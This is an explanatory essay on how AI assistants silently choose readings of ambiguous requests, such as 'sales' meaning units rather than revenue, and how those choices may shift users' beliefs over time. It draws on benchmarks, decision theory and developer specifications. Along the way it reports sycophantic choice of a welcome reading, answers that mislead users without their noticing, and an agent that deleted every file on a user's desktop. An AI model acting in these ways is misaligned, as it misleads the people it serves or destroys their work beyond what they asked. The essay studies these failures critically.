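# Silent interpretive assumptions by AI assistants and their cumulative influence on users

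## What a silent assumption is and how it could influence a user

A silent assumption is a reading of a request that an AI assistant adopts without telling the user that it made a choice. Requests in ordinary language leave a good deal unsaid. For example, suppose a manager asks an assistant, "How did our sales do last year?" "Last year" can mean the calendar year or the company's fiscal year. "Sales" can mean revenue or units sold, and either figure can include or exclude returned goods. Together, these choices give the question eight possible readings.

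This example uses the calendar year and ignores returns. The company sold 3% more units than the year before but took in 2% less revenue. The assistant takes "sales" to mean units sold and replies, "Sales grew 3% last year." The manager pastes the sentence into the annual report. Someone in finance takes "sales" to mean revenue and budgets for another year of 3% growth. If revenue was $9.8 million, finance now budgets for $10.09 million. Had finance known about the 2% fall and assumed another like it, it would have budgeted for $9.60 million. No one wrote a false sentence, but the budgeted revenue is $490,000 higher.

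Real company accounts pose the same problem. *FinInteract* (Wang, Kwok and colleagues, 2026), a set of test questions about company filings, uses the question "What was Meta Platforms' operating income?" For 2023 the answer is $46.75 billion for the whole company and $62.87 billion for Family of Apps, the segment that includes Facebook and Instagram. The filing supports both numbers, though the second is about a third larger. *FinInteract* measures how ambiguous a question is as log₂ *k*, where *k* is the number of plausible readings. It counts three for Meta (the company and two segments), which gives 1.58 bits. The manager's question has eight readings, which gives 3 bits, so three yes-or-no answers would identify the intended one.

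### Requests, forks and default readings

The manager's question is an underspecified request, meaning it leaves out something the assistant must settle before answering. It contains three forks, which are points where a request has two or more reasonable readings that lead to different answers.

*Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) defines ambiguity formally. Let *A(q)* be the set of valid answers to a request *q*. The request is ambiguous if *A(q)* has more than one member. The user has a set of preferences *P*, each of which settles a separate fork, and *q* together with *P* has exactly one valid answer. For the manager, *P* has three members and *A(q)* has up to eight. The number of valid answers is not always the product of the options at each fork, because one fork can depend on another. For example, an assistant that takes "senior employees" to mean older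 employees must then pick an age, while one that takes it to mean rank must pick a rank. *P* excludes anything the user does not care about, where any reasonable assumption will do. The paper's three sets of test requests averaged between 1.16 and 1.55 forks per request, so the manager's question, with three forks, is harder than a typical test item.

Some researchers use "underspecified" more narrowly. *LHAW* (2026), a paper on long tasks for AI agents, applies the word only to requests that lack a fact without which nobody could do the job, and not to requests with several valid readings. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) draws a similar line and adds that ambiguity tends to be easy to notice, since the competing readings are there in the words. That seems too hopeful, because a manager whose company has always worked in fiscal years may never see a second meaning in "last year".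 The broader sense, which covers both kinds of request, is more useful for studying influence, because a user who receives a finished answer cannot tell whether the assistant picked a meaning or filled in a missing fact.

A model's default reading is the one it adopts most often at a given fork. Wang and colleagues use "default" slightly differently, to mean what a non-expert would assume. In the Meta example they apply it to the segment figure, though many people would have guessed the company total. A model's default therefore has to be measured, and it can change when the model does. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studied the instructions people write for large language models, the systems behind AI assistants. The models met unstated requirements 41.1% of the time, but underspecified instructions were twice as likely to give worse results when the model or wording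 changed.

### Types of fork

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, sorted ambiguous factual questions by what was unclear, with categories covering time, place, scope, identity and the meaning of words. Questions about personal data can leave unclear which measure the person wants. *If Only My CGM Could Speak* (2026) describes an assistant for people who wear glucose sensors, and a wearer who asks about yesterday may want to know their average glucose level or how much it varied. Open-ended questions can also be unclear about purpose and values. Ye, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse*, imagine a person who asks whether we should fear death and is told that fear is natural but not useful, although they had not asked whether it was useful.

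| Type | Request | Possible readings | Source of the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | "Who was the president?" | Any of many years | Su and Cardie |
| Place | "When does MasterChef Junior start in 2018?" | The US or the UK broadcast | Su and Cardie |
| Scope | "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" | Europe, the Western Front or a single battle | Su and Cardie |
| Which entity | "Who is Ben Stone?" | Several unrelated characters | Su and Cardie |
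| Meaning of a word | "What is the flower of the dead in Spanish?" | A translation of the phrase, or the flower that has this role in the culture | Su and Cardie |
| Measure | "How was my blood glucose yesterday?" | The average or the variability | *If Only My CGM Could Speak* |
| Purpose | "Should we fear death?" | Whether fear helps, or whether it is justified | Ye and colleagues |
| Values | "Should I see a doctor about this?" | Put comfort first, or put saving the cost of a visit first | Adapted from Ye and colleagues |

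Ye and colleagues compare such hidden choices to the "garden of forking paths", a known problem in statistics. Two analysts with the same data can reach opposite conclusions because they made different but defensible decisions about which outliers to drop or which variables to adjust for. A reader who sees only one of the results cannot tell how much it depended on those decisions.

There is a little evidence on what people leave out of their questions in practice. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a deep research agent, a program that searches in many steps and writes a long report with citations. They kept the conversations in which the researcher rewrote the question after seeing an answer. In 176 of 203 cases, the last version included information missing from the first. Of those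 176 first versions, 45% left out the scope (a period, place, population or field), 37% a precise technical term and 33% a preference about the answer, such as the criteria for a comparison. The sample is small, with only three people, all in technical fields. The missing technical terms still matter, because a user who does not know the precise term may not notice that a vaguer one has several meanings.

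### What an assistant can do at a fork

An assistant can respond to an ambiguous request in four ways. It can ask a clarifying question before answering, such as "Do you want revenue or units?" It can make a stated assumption, naming the reading it chose so that the user can correct it, as in "Taking sales as revenue, they fell 2%." It can answer several readings at once, as in "Units rose 3% and revenue fell 2%." Or it can silently choose one reading.

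*Lexara* (2026), a toolkit for grading AI systems that discuss charts and data, illustrates the second option almost exactly. It gives its top mark for disclosure to a sample reply stating that the figures exclude returns, cover only 2023 and count total revenue instead of net. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) trained models to take the third option by listing the possible readings in one response, each with its own answer.

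Assistants can mix these options within a single reply. "Unit sales grew 3% last year" states one assumption and leaves two silent, so it makes more sense to classify how the assistant handles each fork than to call a whole answer open or silent. Every option takes time or attention, or risks mistakes. Whether a question is worth asking depends on the value of information, which is the expected gain from learning something before acting instead of acting now.

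An assistant can leave an assumption unstated for different reasons. Wen and colleagues sorted the behavior of research agents into Ask, Assume (the agent states an assumption and continues) and Unaware (the agent shows no sign of having recognized the gap). Su and Cardie found that models could often identify a question as ambiguous when asked to judge it, but still answered it directly when asked for an answer. The manager would see the same sentence about 3% growth whether the model missed the ambiguity or recognized it without mentioning it. A developer would need to improve recognition in the first case and give the model an incentive to mention the ambiguity in the second.

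OpenAI's published rules for its models have let the handling of unclear requests depend on the situation. *SpecEval* (2025) quotes an earlier version of the company's Model Spec, which let the assistant combine clarifying questions, stated assumptions and a guess at the most likely meaning. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to "clean up my desktop" and loses every file on it. In that example, the assistant acts on its silent assumption without first giving the user an answer to read.

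OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. According to the company's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand human intentions and values as well as the specific instructions they receive. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that warns against a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants. The passage concerns more serious matters than fiscal years, but the aims of inferring users' intentions and not privately deciding what they want also conflict in small choices. An assistant that infers intentions well will make fewer wrong assumptions, but it may also give users fewer chances to notice that it made any.

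### How it differs from error and from sycophancy

An answer based on a silent assumption can be true under the assistant's reading of the question and still mislead a user who meant something else. A factual error, by contrast, is false under the reading the assistant chose. *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents* (2026) makes this distinction in its scheme for human reviewers, who judge separately whether an agent understood the metric, scope, time range and segment, and whether it used the right tables and calculations.

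Fiscal years can cause either kind of failure. In *FinRetrieval* (2026), a test of agents that look up financial data, one question was about revenue in the fiscal year that ended in March 2023. The agent understood the question and looked up "2023FY", but the data provider labels fiscal years by when they start, so it files that year under 2022. The agent therefore returned the wrong year's revenue. This was an error because the question made clear which year was meant. If the user had written only "revenue in 2023", either year might have been a fair answer.

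Checking sources will catch many errors but few silent assumptions. When Wen and colleagues removed details from research questions, the agents' reports met significantly fewer of the original question's requirements in most of their comparisons, but the share of citations that supported the attached claims did not change significantly. Checking the citations would therefore not have revealed the unmet requirements.

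Automatic grading also has trouble with silent assumptions. The answer key for the glucose assistant allowed one correct answer per question and defined "this afternoon" as 12:00 to 17:00, so an agent that used 13:00 to 18:00 lost marks. A published error rate may therefore include answers that were right under another reading.

Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to defer to the user's view. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026) tested it separately from ambiguity by giving models managers' instructions that rested on flawed assumptions and observing which models objected. An assistant can make a silent assumption even when the user has expressed no view, as with the manager who asked about sales. Sycophancy can still affect which assumption it makes. If the manager had written, "We had a great year, didn't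 we? How did sales do?", a sycophantic assistant might choose units because units give the welcome answer. But sycophancy pushes each user toward what they already think, whereas a default reading pushes everyone who asks the same ambiguous question in the same direction.

### From one answer to a cumulative influence

One misread question is a nuisance. For silent assumptions to have a cumulative influence on a user, four things have to happen:

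1. The assistant chooses a reading silently.
2. The user does not notice the choice.
3. The user's belief or decision moves as a result.
4. The movements from many interactions add up instead of cancelling.

If the manager notices that the assistant took "sales" to mean units and asks again, the influence probably stops there. The rewritten questions that Wen and colleagues collected show that users sometimes repair a request after a poor answer, but not how often, because the researchers selected conversations in which this had happened. One reason users may miss the assistant's choice is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking, even when available evidence contradicts it. For example, the manager may have a revenue spreadsheet open in another window and never look at it.

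An unnoticed choice may have no effect. The manager may have meant units, or may ignore the answer. When the choice does have an effect, one likely mechanism is anchoring, in which the first number, answer or draft a person sees pulls their later judgments toward it. A manager who has read "3%" may set next year's target near that figure and adjust it too little after learning that revenue fell.

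The cumulative effect of silent assumptions depends partly on whether they push in the same direction and how much of the shift lasts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each assumption shifts a user's estimate of something by 0.1 percentage points. If 100 of them push the same way and nothing fades, the total shift is 10 points. If each is as likely to push up as down, they mostly cancel and the typical total is about 1 point, since the typical total of random steps grows with the square root of their number (0.1 × √100). If every assumption pushes the same way but the user keeps only 90% of the accumulated shift from one interaction to the next, the total levels off at 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1 point, however many interactions follow.

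A stable default reading makes accumulation more likely because it keeps the direction constant. So does carry-over, which is treating an assumption made in one turn or session as settled in later ones. If the manager next asks which region did best, the assistant may rank the regions by units without saying so. According to *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, an assumption from an early turn shapes all later turns, and the user may see it only in the final answer, if at all. A change of model can interrupt accumulation. If the new version interprets "sales" as revenue, the drift toward units is interrupted, but the annual report's figures are no longer comparable with last year's.

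The cumulative result is called interpretive drift, the movement of a user's work or beliefs toward an assistant's default readings over many interactions. In the sales example, the company would come to judge its years by units sold without anyone having decided that it should. Drift can be harmless, or even helpful if the default is a better measure than the one the company used before.

Different kinds of evidence test different steps in how a silent assumption could influence a user. Researchers can use theory to work out when a silent choice is reasonable. Without involving users, tests of models show how often assistants choose silently, and repeated runs of the same request show how much the answer depends on the interpretation chosen. Controlled experiments can establish whether users notice the choice and whether their judgments shift, usually within a single session. Records of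 real use show how often users correct an assistant, though a user who never objects may have agreed with the interpretation or failed to notice it. Only studies that follow the same people over time can directly test whether these shifts accumulate.

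## Theory: when to ask, when to state an assumption and when to guess

The best way to handle an ambiguity depends on the request. Asking about fiscal years before giving every sales figure would waste a manager's time, but guessing which files to delete could destroy a year's work. Decision theory offers a way to compare the options by weighing the likelihood and harm of a wrong guess against the burden of answering a question.

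### The value of a question

Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, applied this reasoning to software in 1999 in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. In a mixed-initiative interface, either the person or the software can take the next step. Horvitz's example was LookOut, a program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It could do nothing, ask whether the user wanted help, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment. Horvitz compared the expected utility of each option, which is the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The best option was to do nothing when the probability was low, ask when it was in the middle, and act when it was high. The middle range was narrower for users who disliked interruptions.

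M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, build on two of Horvitz's twelve principles. The second concerns "uncertainty about a user's goals", and the fifth recommends "dialog to resolve key uncertainties". The word "key" matters, because most of what a request leaves out makes no difference to the user. They define the value of a clarifying question as follows:

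V(a | h) = E over o [ max over y of E[U(y) | h, a, o] ] − max over y of E[U(y) | h]

Here *h* is the conversation so far, *a* is a question the assistant could ask, *o* is the user's reply and *y* is a result the assistant could deliver. *U(y)* is how useful that result would be to this user. *E* is a probability-weighted average, the vertical bar means "given", and "max over *y*" picks the result with the highest expected usefulness. The second half of the formula is the best the assistant can expect if it answers now. The first half is the best it can expect after hearing the reply, averaged over the possible replies. The difference is the value of the question, *V*.

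A question has value only if some possible reply would change the result. M R and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a picture of a family having breakfast. The assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. If the picture is an advertisement for a furniture catalog, the question about the table is probably worth more.

The formula leaves out the burden that questions place on the user. One can subtract a penalty for each question, as Horvitz's approach allows, or limit the number of questions, as M R and colleagues do. They also simulate impatient users, who may stop answering at any point. With a limit of ten questions, their model gives a probability of (5/10)^1.5, or about 35%, that the user will answer no more than five. An assistant with such a user should ask its most valuable question first. The exponent of 1.5 is a guess at how patience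 runs out and wasn't estimated from real conversations.

### The sales example in numbers

The manager's question about sales illustrates the trade-off. This example considers only whether "sales" means units or revenue, and all its numbers are invented. Suppose the assistant's default reading is wrong 30% of the time. An error the manager never notices carries a penalty of 10, in arbitrary units, because it ends up in the budget. An error they notice carries a penalty of 1.5 for the trouble of asking again. The penalty is 1 for a clarifying question and 0.1 for a stated assumption, since the manager has to read a few more words.

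Let *q* be the probability that the manager notices a wrong reading. The expected loss from answering without asking is:

Loss = 0.3 × [(1 − q) × 10 + q × 1.5] + the cost of stating the assumption, if any

Suppose the manager notices only 20% of wrong readings when the assistant is silent. The expected loss is then 0.3 × (8 + 0.3), or 2.49. If stating the assumption raises *q* to 0.5, the loss falls to 1.83, and at 0.9 it falls to 0.81. If the assistant asks and the reply makes the correct reading clear, the loss is 1.00.

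| Option | Loss if an unnoticed error costs 10 | Loss if an unnoticed error costs 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Guess silently (q = 0.2) | 2.49 | 0.57 |
| State the assumption (q = 0.5) | 1.83 | 0.63 |
| State the assumption (q = 0.9) | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Ask | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Suppose an unnoticed error carries a loss of 10 and asking a question carries a loss of 1. Stating an assumption then beats asking only if *q*, the share of users who would check it, is above about 0.82. By the formula, a question is worth 2.49 before its loss is subtracted if the assistant could otherwise only guess silently, so the assistant should ask. If it could instead state an assumption that 90% of users would check, the question is worth only 0.81, which is less than the loss from asking, so it should not ask.

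The manager might only be curious about last year and not plan to use the figure. If an unnoticed error therefore carries a loss of only 2, silence is better than asking and slightly better than stating the assumption at *q* = 0.5. Stating it would have to raise *q* from 0.2 to about 0.87 to justify even the small burden it adds. In the version with the higher loss, a rise of 4 percentage points is enough.

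The best choice also depends on how likely the default is to be wrong. Suppose the cost is still the higher one, and *q* is 0.2 for silence and 0.5 for a stated assumption. Silence is then best if the default is wrong less than about 4% of the time, stating the assumption is best between 4% and 16%, and asking is best above that. These ranges resemble LookOut's, but add stating an assumption as an option between guessing and asking.

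A fork can leave the assistant more uncertain and still matter less. Suppose the manager is equally likely to want returns included or excluded, but a mistake causes a loss of only 1 whether or not they notice it. That fork carries a full bit of uncertainty, compared with 0.88 bits for the one between units and revenue. But the expected loss from guessing about returns is 0.5, which is less than the loss from asking a question. Counting readings, as *FinInteract* does, therefore shows how ambiguous a request is but not which question to ask.

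The calculation also depends on how often the reply helps. If one reply in five doesn't help and the assistant then guesses silently, the expected loss from asking is about 1.50, and stating becomes the better option once *q* passes about 0.63. Replies could easily be this unhelpful if the assistant asks about a technical distinction that the manager does not know.

Repetition strengthens the case for asking. Suppose the manager asks for the sales figure every month for a year and permanently corrects a wrong reading the first time they notice it. If an unnoticed error causes a loss of 10, the expected loss from silence over the year is about 11.6. Even if an unnoticed error causes a loss of only 2, the expected loss is about 2.65, compared with 1 for asking once and remembering the answer. An assistant that weighs each request separately will therefore ask too little about recurring forks,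 which are the ones most likely to produce interpretive drift. Remembering the answer is also risky, because a manager who wanted units in March may want revenue for the annual report.

The best policy depends on *q*, which cannot be derived from theory. Experiments are needed to measure how often people notice a wrong reading, with and without a stated assumption. *q* may also fall with use. A manager who has read "Taking sales as units" above fifty correct answers may have stopped reading it by the time the assumption is wrong.

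### Why people leave so much unsaid

The psychologist Herbert Clark's theory of grounding explains why people leave out details even when doing so can have serious consequences. Grounding is the process by which people in a conversation establish that they have understood each other. Clark and Susan Brennan argued in 1991 that speakers seek only as much understanding as their current purposes require. Someone dictating a phone number will want every digit confirmed, but a nod is enough for a remark about the weather.

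The theory also holds that people try to minimize their joint effort, not just the speaker's. In a 1986 experiment by Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs, one person described a set of abstract figures so that a partner, who could not see them, could put their own copies in the same order. Each pair did this six times, and the describers used about 41 words per figure in the first round and about 8 in the last. A long description of someone skating with both arms out in front became "the ice skater", which was enough because the partners had by then agreed on what it meant.

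Leaving things unsaid is efficient as long as the listener can easily point out when something is unclear. If the manager asks a colleague the sales question, the colleague may know from years of working together that "sales" means revenue, or can quickly ask "Revenue?" if not. The colleague's reply also shows how they understood the question, so the manager can correct any misunderstanding. People used to talking this way will probably type the same short requests to an assistant that lacks the shared history.

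An assistant's answer can serve the same purpose as that next remark, but only if it shows how the assistant interpreted the question. The manager can object to "Unit sales grew 3%" if they meant something else, but "Sales grew 3%" repeats the ambiguous word and so fits whichever meaning they had in mind. Often the shortest way to state an assumption is to replace an ambiguous noun with a precise one, which here adds a single word.

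Clark's theory describes people who share the effort of a conversation. Long answers take time to compose, which discourages unnecessary detail. An assistant can produce ten caveats with almost no effort, but the user still has to read them. An assistant that aims to minimize joint effort should therefore give the user's reading time much more weight than its own work.

### Users who have not decided what they want

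The value-of-information formula assumes that the user already values each possible result to some degree, and that the assistant could learn how much by asking. But Jo, De Simone and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alignment Has a Fantasia Problem* that people often turn to an assistant before they have formed a goal. The title refers to the Disney film in which an enchanted broom carries water as instructed until the room floods. In a "Fantasia interaction", the assistant commits to a definite reading of a prompt that was only an early sign of what the user might want.

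They suggest that people write such prompts because they prefer quick results to planning, misjudge what kinds of help an assistant can give, and often find out what they want only by seeing possibilities. In *Envisioning*, Subramonyam and Seifert (2025) make a related distinction between not knowing how to instruct a model and not knowing what the task should be. They call the second problem the "intentionality gap", which more careful wording cannot close.

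According to Jo and colleagues, most machine-learning work on clarifying questions treats users as oracles who already know what they want and only need to be asked. The study by M R and colleagues is an example. Their simulated user had a complete description of an image from the start, and their human participants had a target picture in front of them. This design can show how well questions recover an existing intention. A student who asks for a university personal statement has no such target, and questions about length and tone will not help the student work out which story to tell.

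The objection has less force for the sales question. A manager who had never thought about the difference between revenue and units can still answer "Revenue or units?", and the question may be useful because it makes them think. Their reply is then weaker evidence, because it is a new decision rather than a report of what they meant. Someone with no preference may just pick the first option. Giving both figures avoids this problem and also shows the manager that the two lead to opposite conclusions.

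An assistant can't show every reading of a request for a personal statement, and here the objection is much stronger. Jo and colleagues warn that a first draft can anchor the applicant to its structure, tone and themes, so that later edits stay close to it. They expect the effect to be worst for people with weak initial preferences. These users are also the least likely to catch a wrong reading, because they have no settled intention to compare it with. Their satisfaction is also poor evidence that the reading was right. In another of the paper's examples, a burned-out user asks for productivity tips, feels better after getting them and keeps returning with the same problem.

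Jo and colleagues support their argument with illustrative conversations and a qualitative trial of two existing training methods, CollabLLM and STaR-GATE. They do not estimate how many real requests come from people with unformed goals. If the share is large, silent guessing is harder to justify, since a guess would then shape the goal as well as the answer, but so is asking a simple clarifying question. They propose "productive friction", pauses that help people reflect on what kind of help they need. These pauses would delay users who already know, so an assistant would still need a way to tell the two groups apart.

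### Words whose meaning is in dispute

A company can define "sales" as revenue without wronging anyone, but Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, discuss terms such as "qualified", "appropriate" and "hate speech", which have several legitimate meanings that people argue over. They call it "ambiguity collapse" when a model settles on one meaning and so bypasses the deliberation and dispute through which people would normally decide what the word means. The definition covers words with separate meanings, such as physical or emotional "harm", and words with blurred edges, such as "tall", but excludes words that clearly have one correct sense in context.

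The loss calculation needs a probability that the assistant's reading is wrong, but if an employer asks for the most "qualified" applicants and has no fixed criterion, no reading is wrong in that sense. The assistant's choice of reading can still do harm. The harms Gur-Arieh and colleagues list include replacing the user's reasons with the model's own criteria while presenting the result as neutral. Another is lock-in, where later users treat the model's first interpretation as settled. Users can also lose the thinking that an ambiguous word would have prompted. For this, the paper borrows an example from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen. Applicants to American law schools once read about schools and visited campuses to work out what they valued. After one ranking became dominant, they could rely on it without asking what "best" meant to them.

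People also decide what disputed words mean, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that language models differ in scale, in how people treat their answers and in the lack of procedures for appeal. In 2023, for example, an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to screen its library catalogue for books that depicted "sex acts", which a state law prohibited. If a committee had made the decisions, parents could have asked its members for reasons. The difference in how people treat answers is less certain. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest only that people are "perhaps" more likely to treat a person's answer than a model's as an input to their own thinking.

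Scale seems to be the strongest of these points. An applicant can try another employer if one has an odd idea of "qualified", but if many employers use the same model with the same default reading, the applicant may be rejected every time. A clarifying question would help each employer apply their own criterion but would give the applicant no say. A stated assumption could do more for the applicant if it stays attached to the shortlist, because others could then see the criterion and challenge it. A calculation that includes only the effects on the user would leave out this benefit.

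The objection applies more to some disputed words than to others. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models often have to choose one meaning to be useful, and that a choice becomes a concern only if it causes one of the harms they describe. A parent who asks whether a film is "appropriate" for a six-year-old probably wants a verdict with a reason rather than a discussion of different theories of childhood. The case for stating the criterion is much stronger when an institution uses the answer to make decisions about other people. The paper is conceptual, so it shows what could go wrong but doesn't measure how often it does.

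### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI's guidance has become more specific about unstated choices. In the February 2025 version of its Model Spec, the rule on stating assumptions and asking clarifying questions was only a guideline, the document's weakest level of authority, according to Mowshowitz in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Under definitions OpenAI published in October 2025, contextual cues, background knowledge or the user's history can override a guideline without an explicit instruction. An assistant might therefore have stated fewer assumptions to a user who always wrote in a hurry, even if the user never asked it to.

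The October 2026 revision of OpenAI's Model Spec added a section on context, which covers past conversations, stored memories, files and tool results. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German trade site, the model should disclose its assumption or ask, rather than decide silently, when something is unclear or sensitive or when an action is costly. In one example, an agent pays bills automatically but checks with the user if a payee's bank details have changed. This fits the loss calculation, since asking takes a moment and a payment to a fraudster may be impossible to recover.

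The same section covers when earlier context still applies. The October 2025 version told the assistant to lean toward treating earlier context as relevant when it could not tell whether the user had changed the subject. According to KIberblick, under the new text the assistant should not treat a one-time request as a lasting preference unless the user says it is one. It should also distinguish what the user said from what it inferred, and an inferred preference must never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher authority. If a manager once asked for units in a warehouse report, the assistant should not assume they want units in the annual report.

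The guidance on context is in some tension with the rule on disclosure. Mowshowitz, who compared the old and new versions, summarizes the guidance as telling the model to work in what it knows silently or naturally where possible. According to KIberblick, the model should answer fully and correctly if a user asks how it used context, but a user who has not noticed an assumption has no reason to ask. Disclosure then depends on whether the model recognizes that the matter is unclear. If it is confident that "sales" means units, the rule may never apply.

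The revised Spec also covers unformed goals. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI gives the example of a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise this possibility, but it should not treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as a decision the user has already made. Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases. The changed bank details are one such example, since almost anyone would check. An ordinary request for a sales figure is harder, because there are reasons both to state the assumption and to leave it unstated.

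Anthropic takes a different approach in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. Under the constitution, Claude should read requests neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several options, while someone who asks for better flow in an essay probably does not want its content changed. Claude should ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous. On long tasks, where waiting for a reply can waste time, Anthropic suggests that Claude look for ways to keep working, such as making its choices clear and reversible, so that errors are easier for the user to notice and easier to fix.

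Product documentation shows that some companies design their AI tools to ask questions before starting substantial work. OpenAI's 2025 developer documentation described how ChatGPT's deep research feature asked clarifying questions before starting a report. Developers who called the research model directly had to build that step themselves. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its programming agent, describes a planning mode in which the agent can ask about requirements and propose a plan before it edits any files. If a wrong reading wastes a 30-minute run and a question takes 20 seconds to answer, asking saves time on average once the chance of a wrong reading exceeds about 1.1%. This calculation assumes that the user is still there to answer. It also doesn't apply when another program receives the model's output, because a question in place of the expected data could make that program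 fail.

Models do not always follow their developers' written rules. OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). *SpecEval* tested an older generation of models against their developers' published rules, using each developer's own model as the judge. Anthropic's models complied in about 82% of cases, OpenAI's in 76% and Google's in 64%. Those averages cover dozens of rules, most of them unrelated to ambiguity, and the judges sometimes applied the rules too literally. For example, they marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR because OpenAI's rule on imminent danger called for only generic advice.

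## Tests of models: do they notice ambiguity and say so?

Under developers' rules, models should ask for clarification or state an assumption when a request is unclear. Su and Cardie tested what models do without a reminder by giving ten of them 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a collection of real search queries for which annotators had looked for every plausible answer. The annotators had found several readings for 575 of the questions and one for the other 425. They had also rewritten the ambiguous questions as 2,460 more specific ones, about 4.3 for each original.

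The researchers first had each model answer the questions. They then gave it a definition of ambiguity and had it judge whether each question was ambiguous. Finally, another model, GPT-5-nano, checked each reply from the first step for an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question.

| Model | Judged ambiguous questions ambiguous | Judged clear questions ambiguous | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions |
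|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.2% | 60.5% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.3% | 49.2% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61.2% | 41.4% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 2.8% |
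| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0% | 63.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

Eight of the ten models recognized between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge whether they were ambiguous. When asked to answer the questions, no model requested clarification on more than 4.9% of them. The models almost never refused. Seven answered more than 95% of the ambiguous questions, and the lowest rate for any model was 85.7%.

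Su and Cardie describe this pattern as "knowing but not showing", but the second column of figures suggests that some of the models could barely tell ambiguous questions from clear ones. Qwen2.5-14B judged 70% of the ambiguous questions to be ambiguous, along with 68% of the clear ones, which annotators had rewritten to have only one reading. GPT-4.1 did better, at 76% against 52%, but still judged more than half of the clear questions to be ambiguous. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked about clear questions slightly more often than about ambiguous ones.

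These false alarms make it easier to understand why a model might stay silent. If GPT-4.1 had asked a question every time it judged a query ambiguous, it would have asked about 654 of the 1,000, and 220 of those queries were clear. If only 20% of the queries had been ambiguous, about 73% of its questions would have been unnecessary. With judgments this unreliable, stating an assumption would have burdened users much less than asking a question.

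Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made them more accurate but even less likely to ask for clarification. On average, accuracy rose from 54% to 67% on clear questions and from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones. Eight models asked for clarification on ambiguous questions less often, and two asked at the same rate. GPT-4o also became worse at recognizing ambiguity, dropping from 80% to 62%. Su and Cardie suspect that models treat a supporting passage as a sign that the question is answerable. A manager's assistant could make the same mistake if it searched the company's files for "sales", found a table of units, and answered from it without checking that the manager wanted units.

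Models also differed from human annotators in the kinds of ambiguity they noticed. They more often explained an ambiguity as two things sharing a name, and less often as a question of scope. The researchers studied by Wen and colleagues left scope out of their first questions more often than any other detail, so overlooking it could matter in practice.

The figures measure how often models ask clarifying questions, which only approximates how often they make silent assumptions. GPT-5-nano, which labeled the replies, had no category for stated assumptions, so a reply beginning "In the United States" counted as an ordinary answer. Its labels were also somewhat inconsistent. It found almost no refusals or questions in GPT-4.1's replies to ambiguous questions, so it should have labeled about 99% of them as only answers, but it gave that label to 92%.

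AmbigQA also can't show what the original searchers were unsure about, because its annotators saw the queries but not the people who typed them. Someone in Ohio who asks when *MasterChef Junior* starts probably wants the American date and has never thought about a British version. The question is ambiguous, but a model that silently assumes the American version has served this person well. A benchmark without users can count how often a model leaves an ambiguity unmentioned, but it can't show how often that misleads someone.

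### Newer models ask more often

Most of the models Su and Cardie tested were already old when they published their results in May 2026. (The two Claude models are version 3.5 in the text but 4.5 in one appendix table.) *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) compared 25 models, including several newer ones. One part of the benchmark contains 500 simulated requests that each lack crucial information. OpenAI's o3 graded the replies. Each reply started with ten points and lost four if its questions didn't address the most important missing information.

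The average score was 24.2%, and 12 of the older models scored below 10%. Four of the newest, Claude Opus 4.1, Grok 4 and two versions of GPT-5, scored between 62% and 81%. The scores measure quality, not how often a model asked, but a model could hardly score that high without asking often, so the trend from older models to those of mid-2025 was clearly upward.

One older model, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was an exception. It scored 66.9%, but its score dropped with almost any addition to the request, even a word limit. Su and Cardie found that a model they also call Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked for clarification on only 2.3% of ambiguous questions. The type of request probably explains much of the difference. A model can give a plausible answer to a trivia question with two readings, but the requests in *HumanAgencyBench* were hard to answer well without more information.

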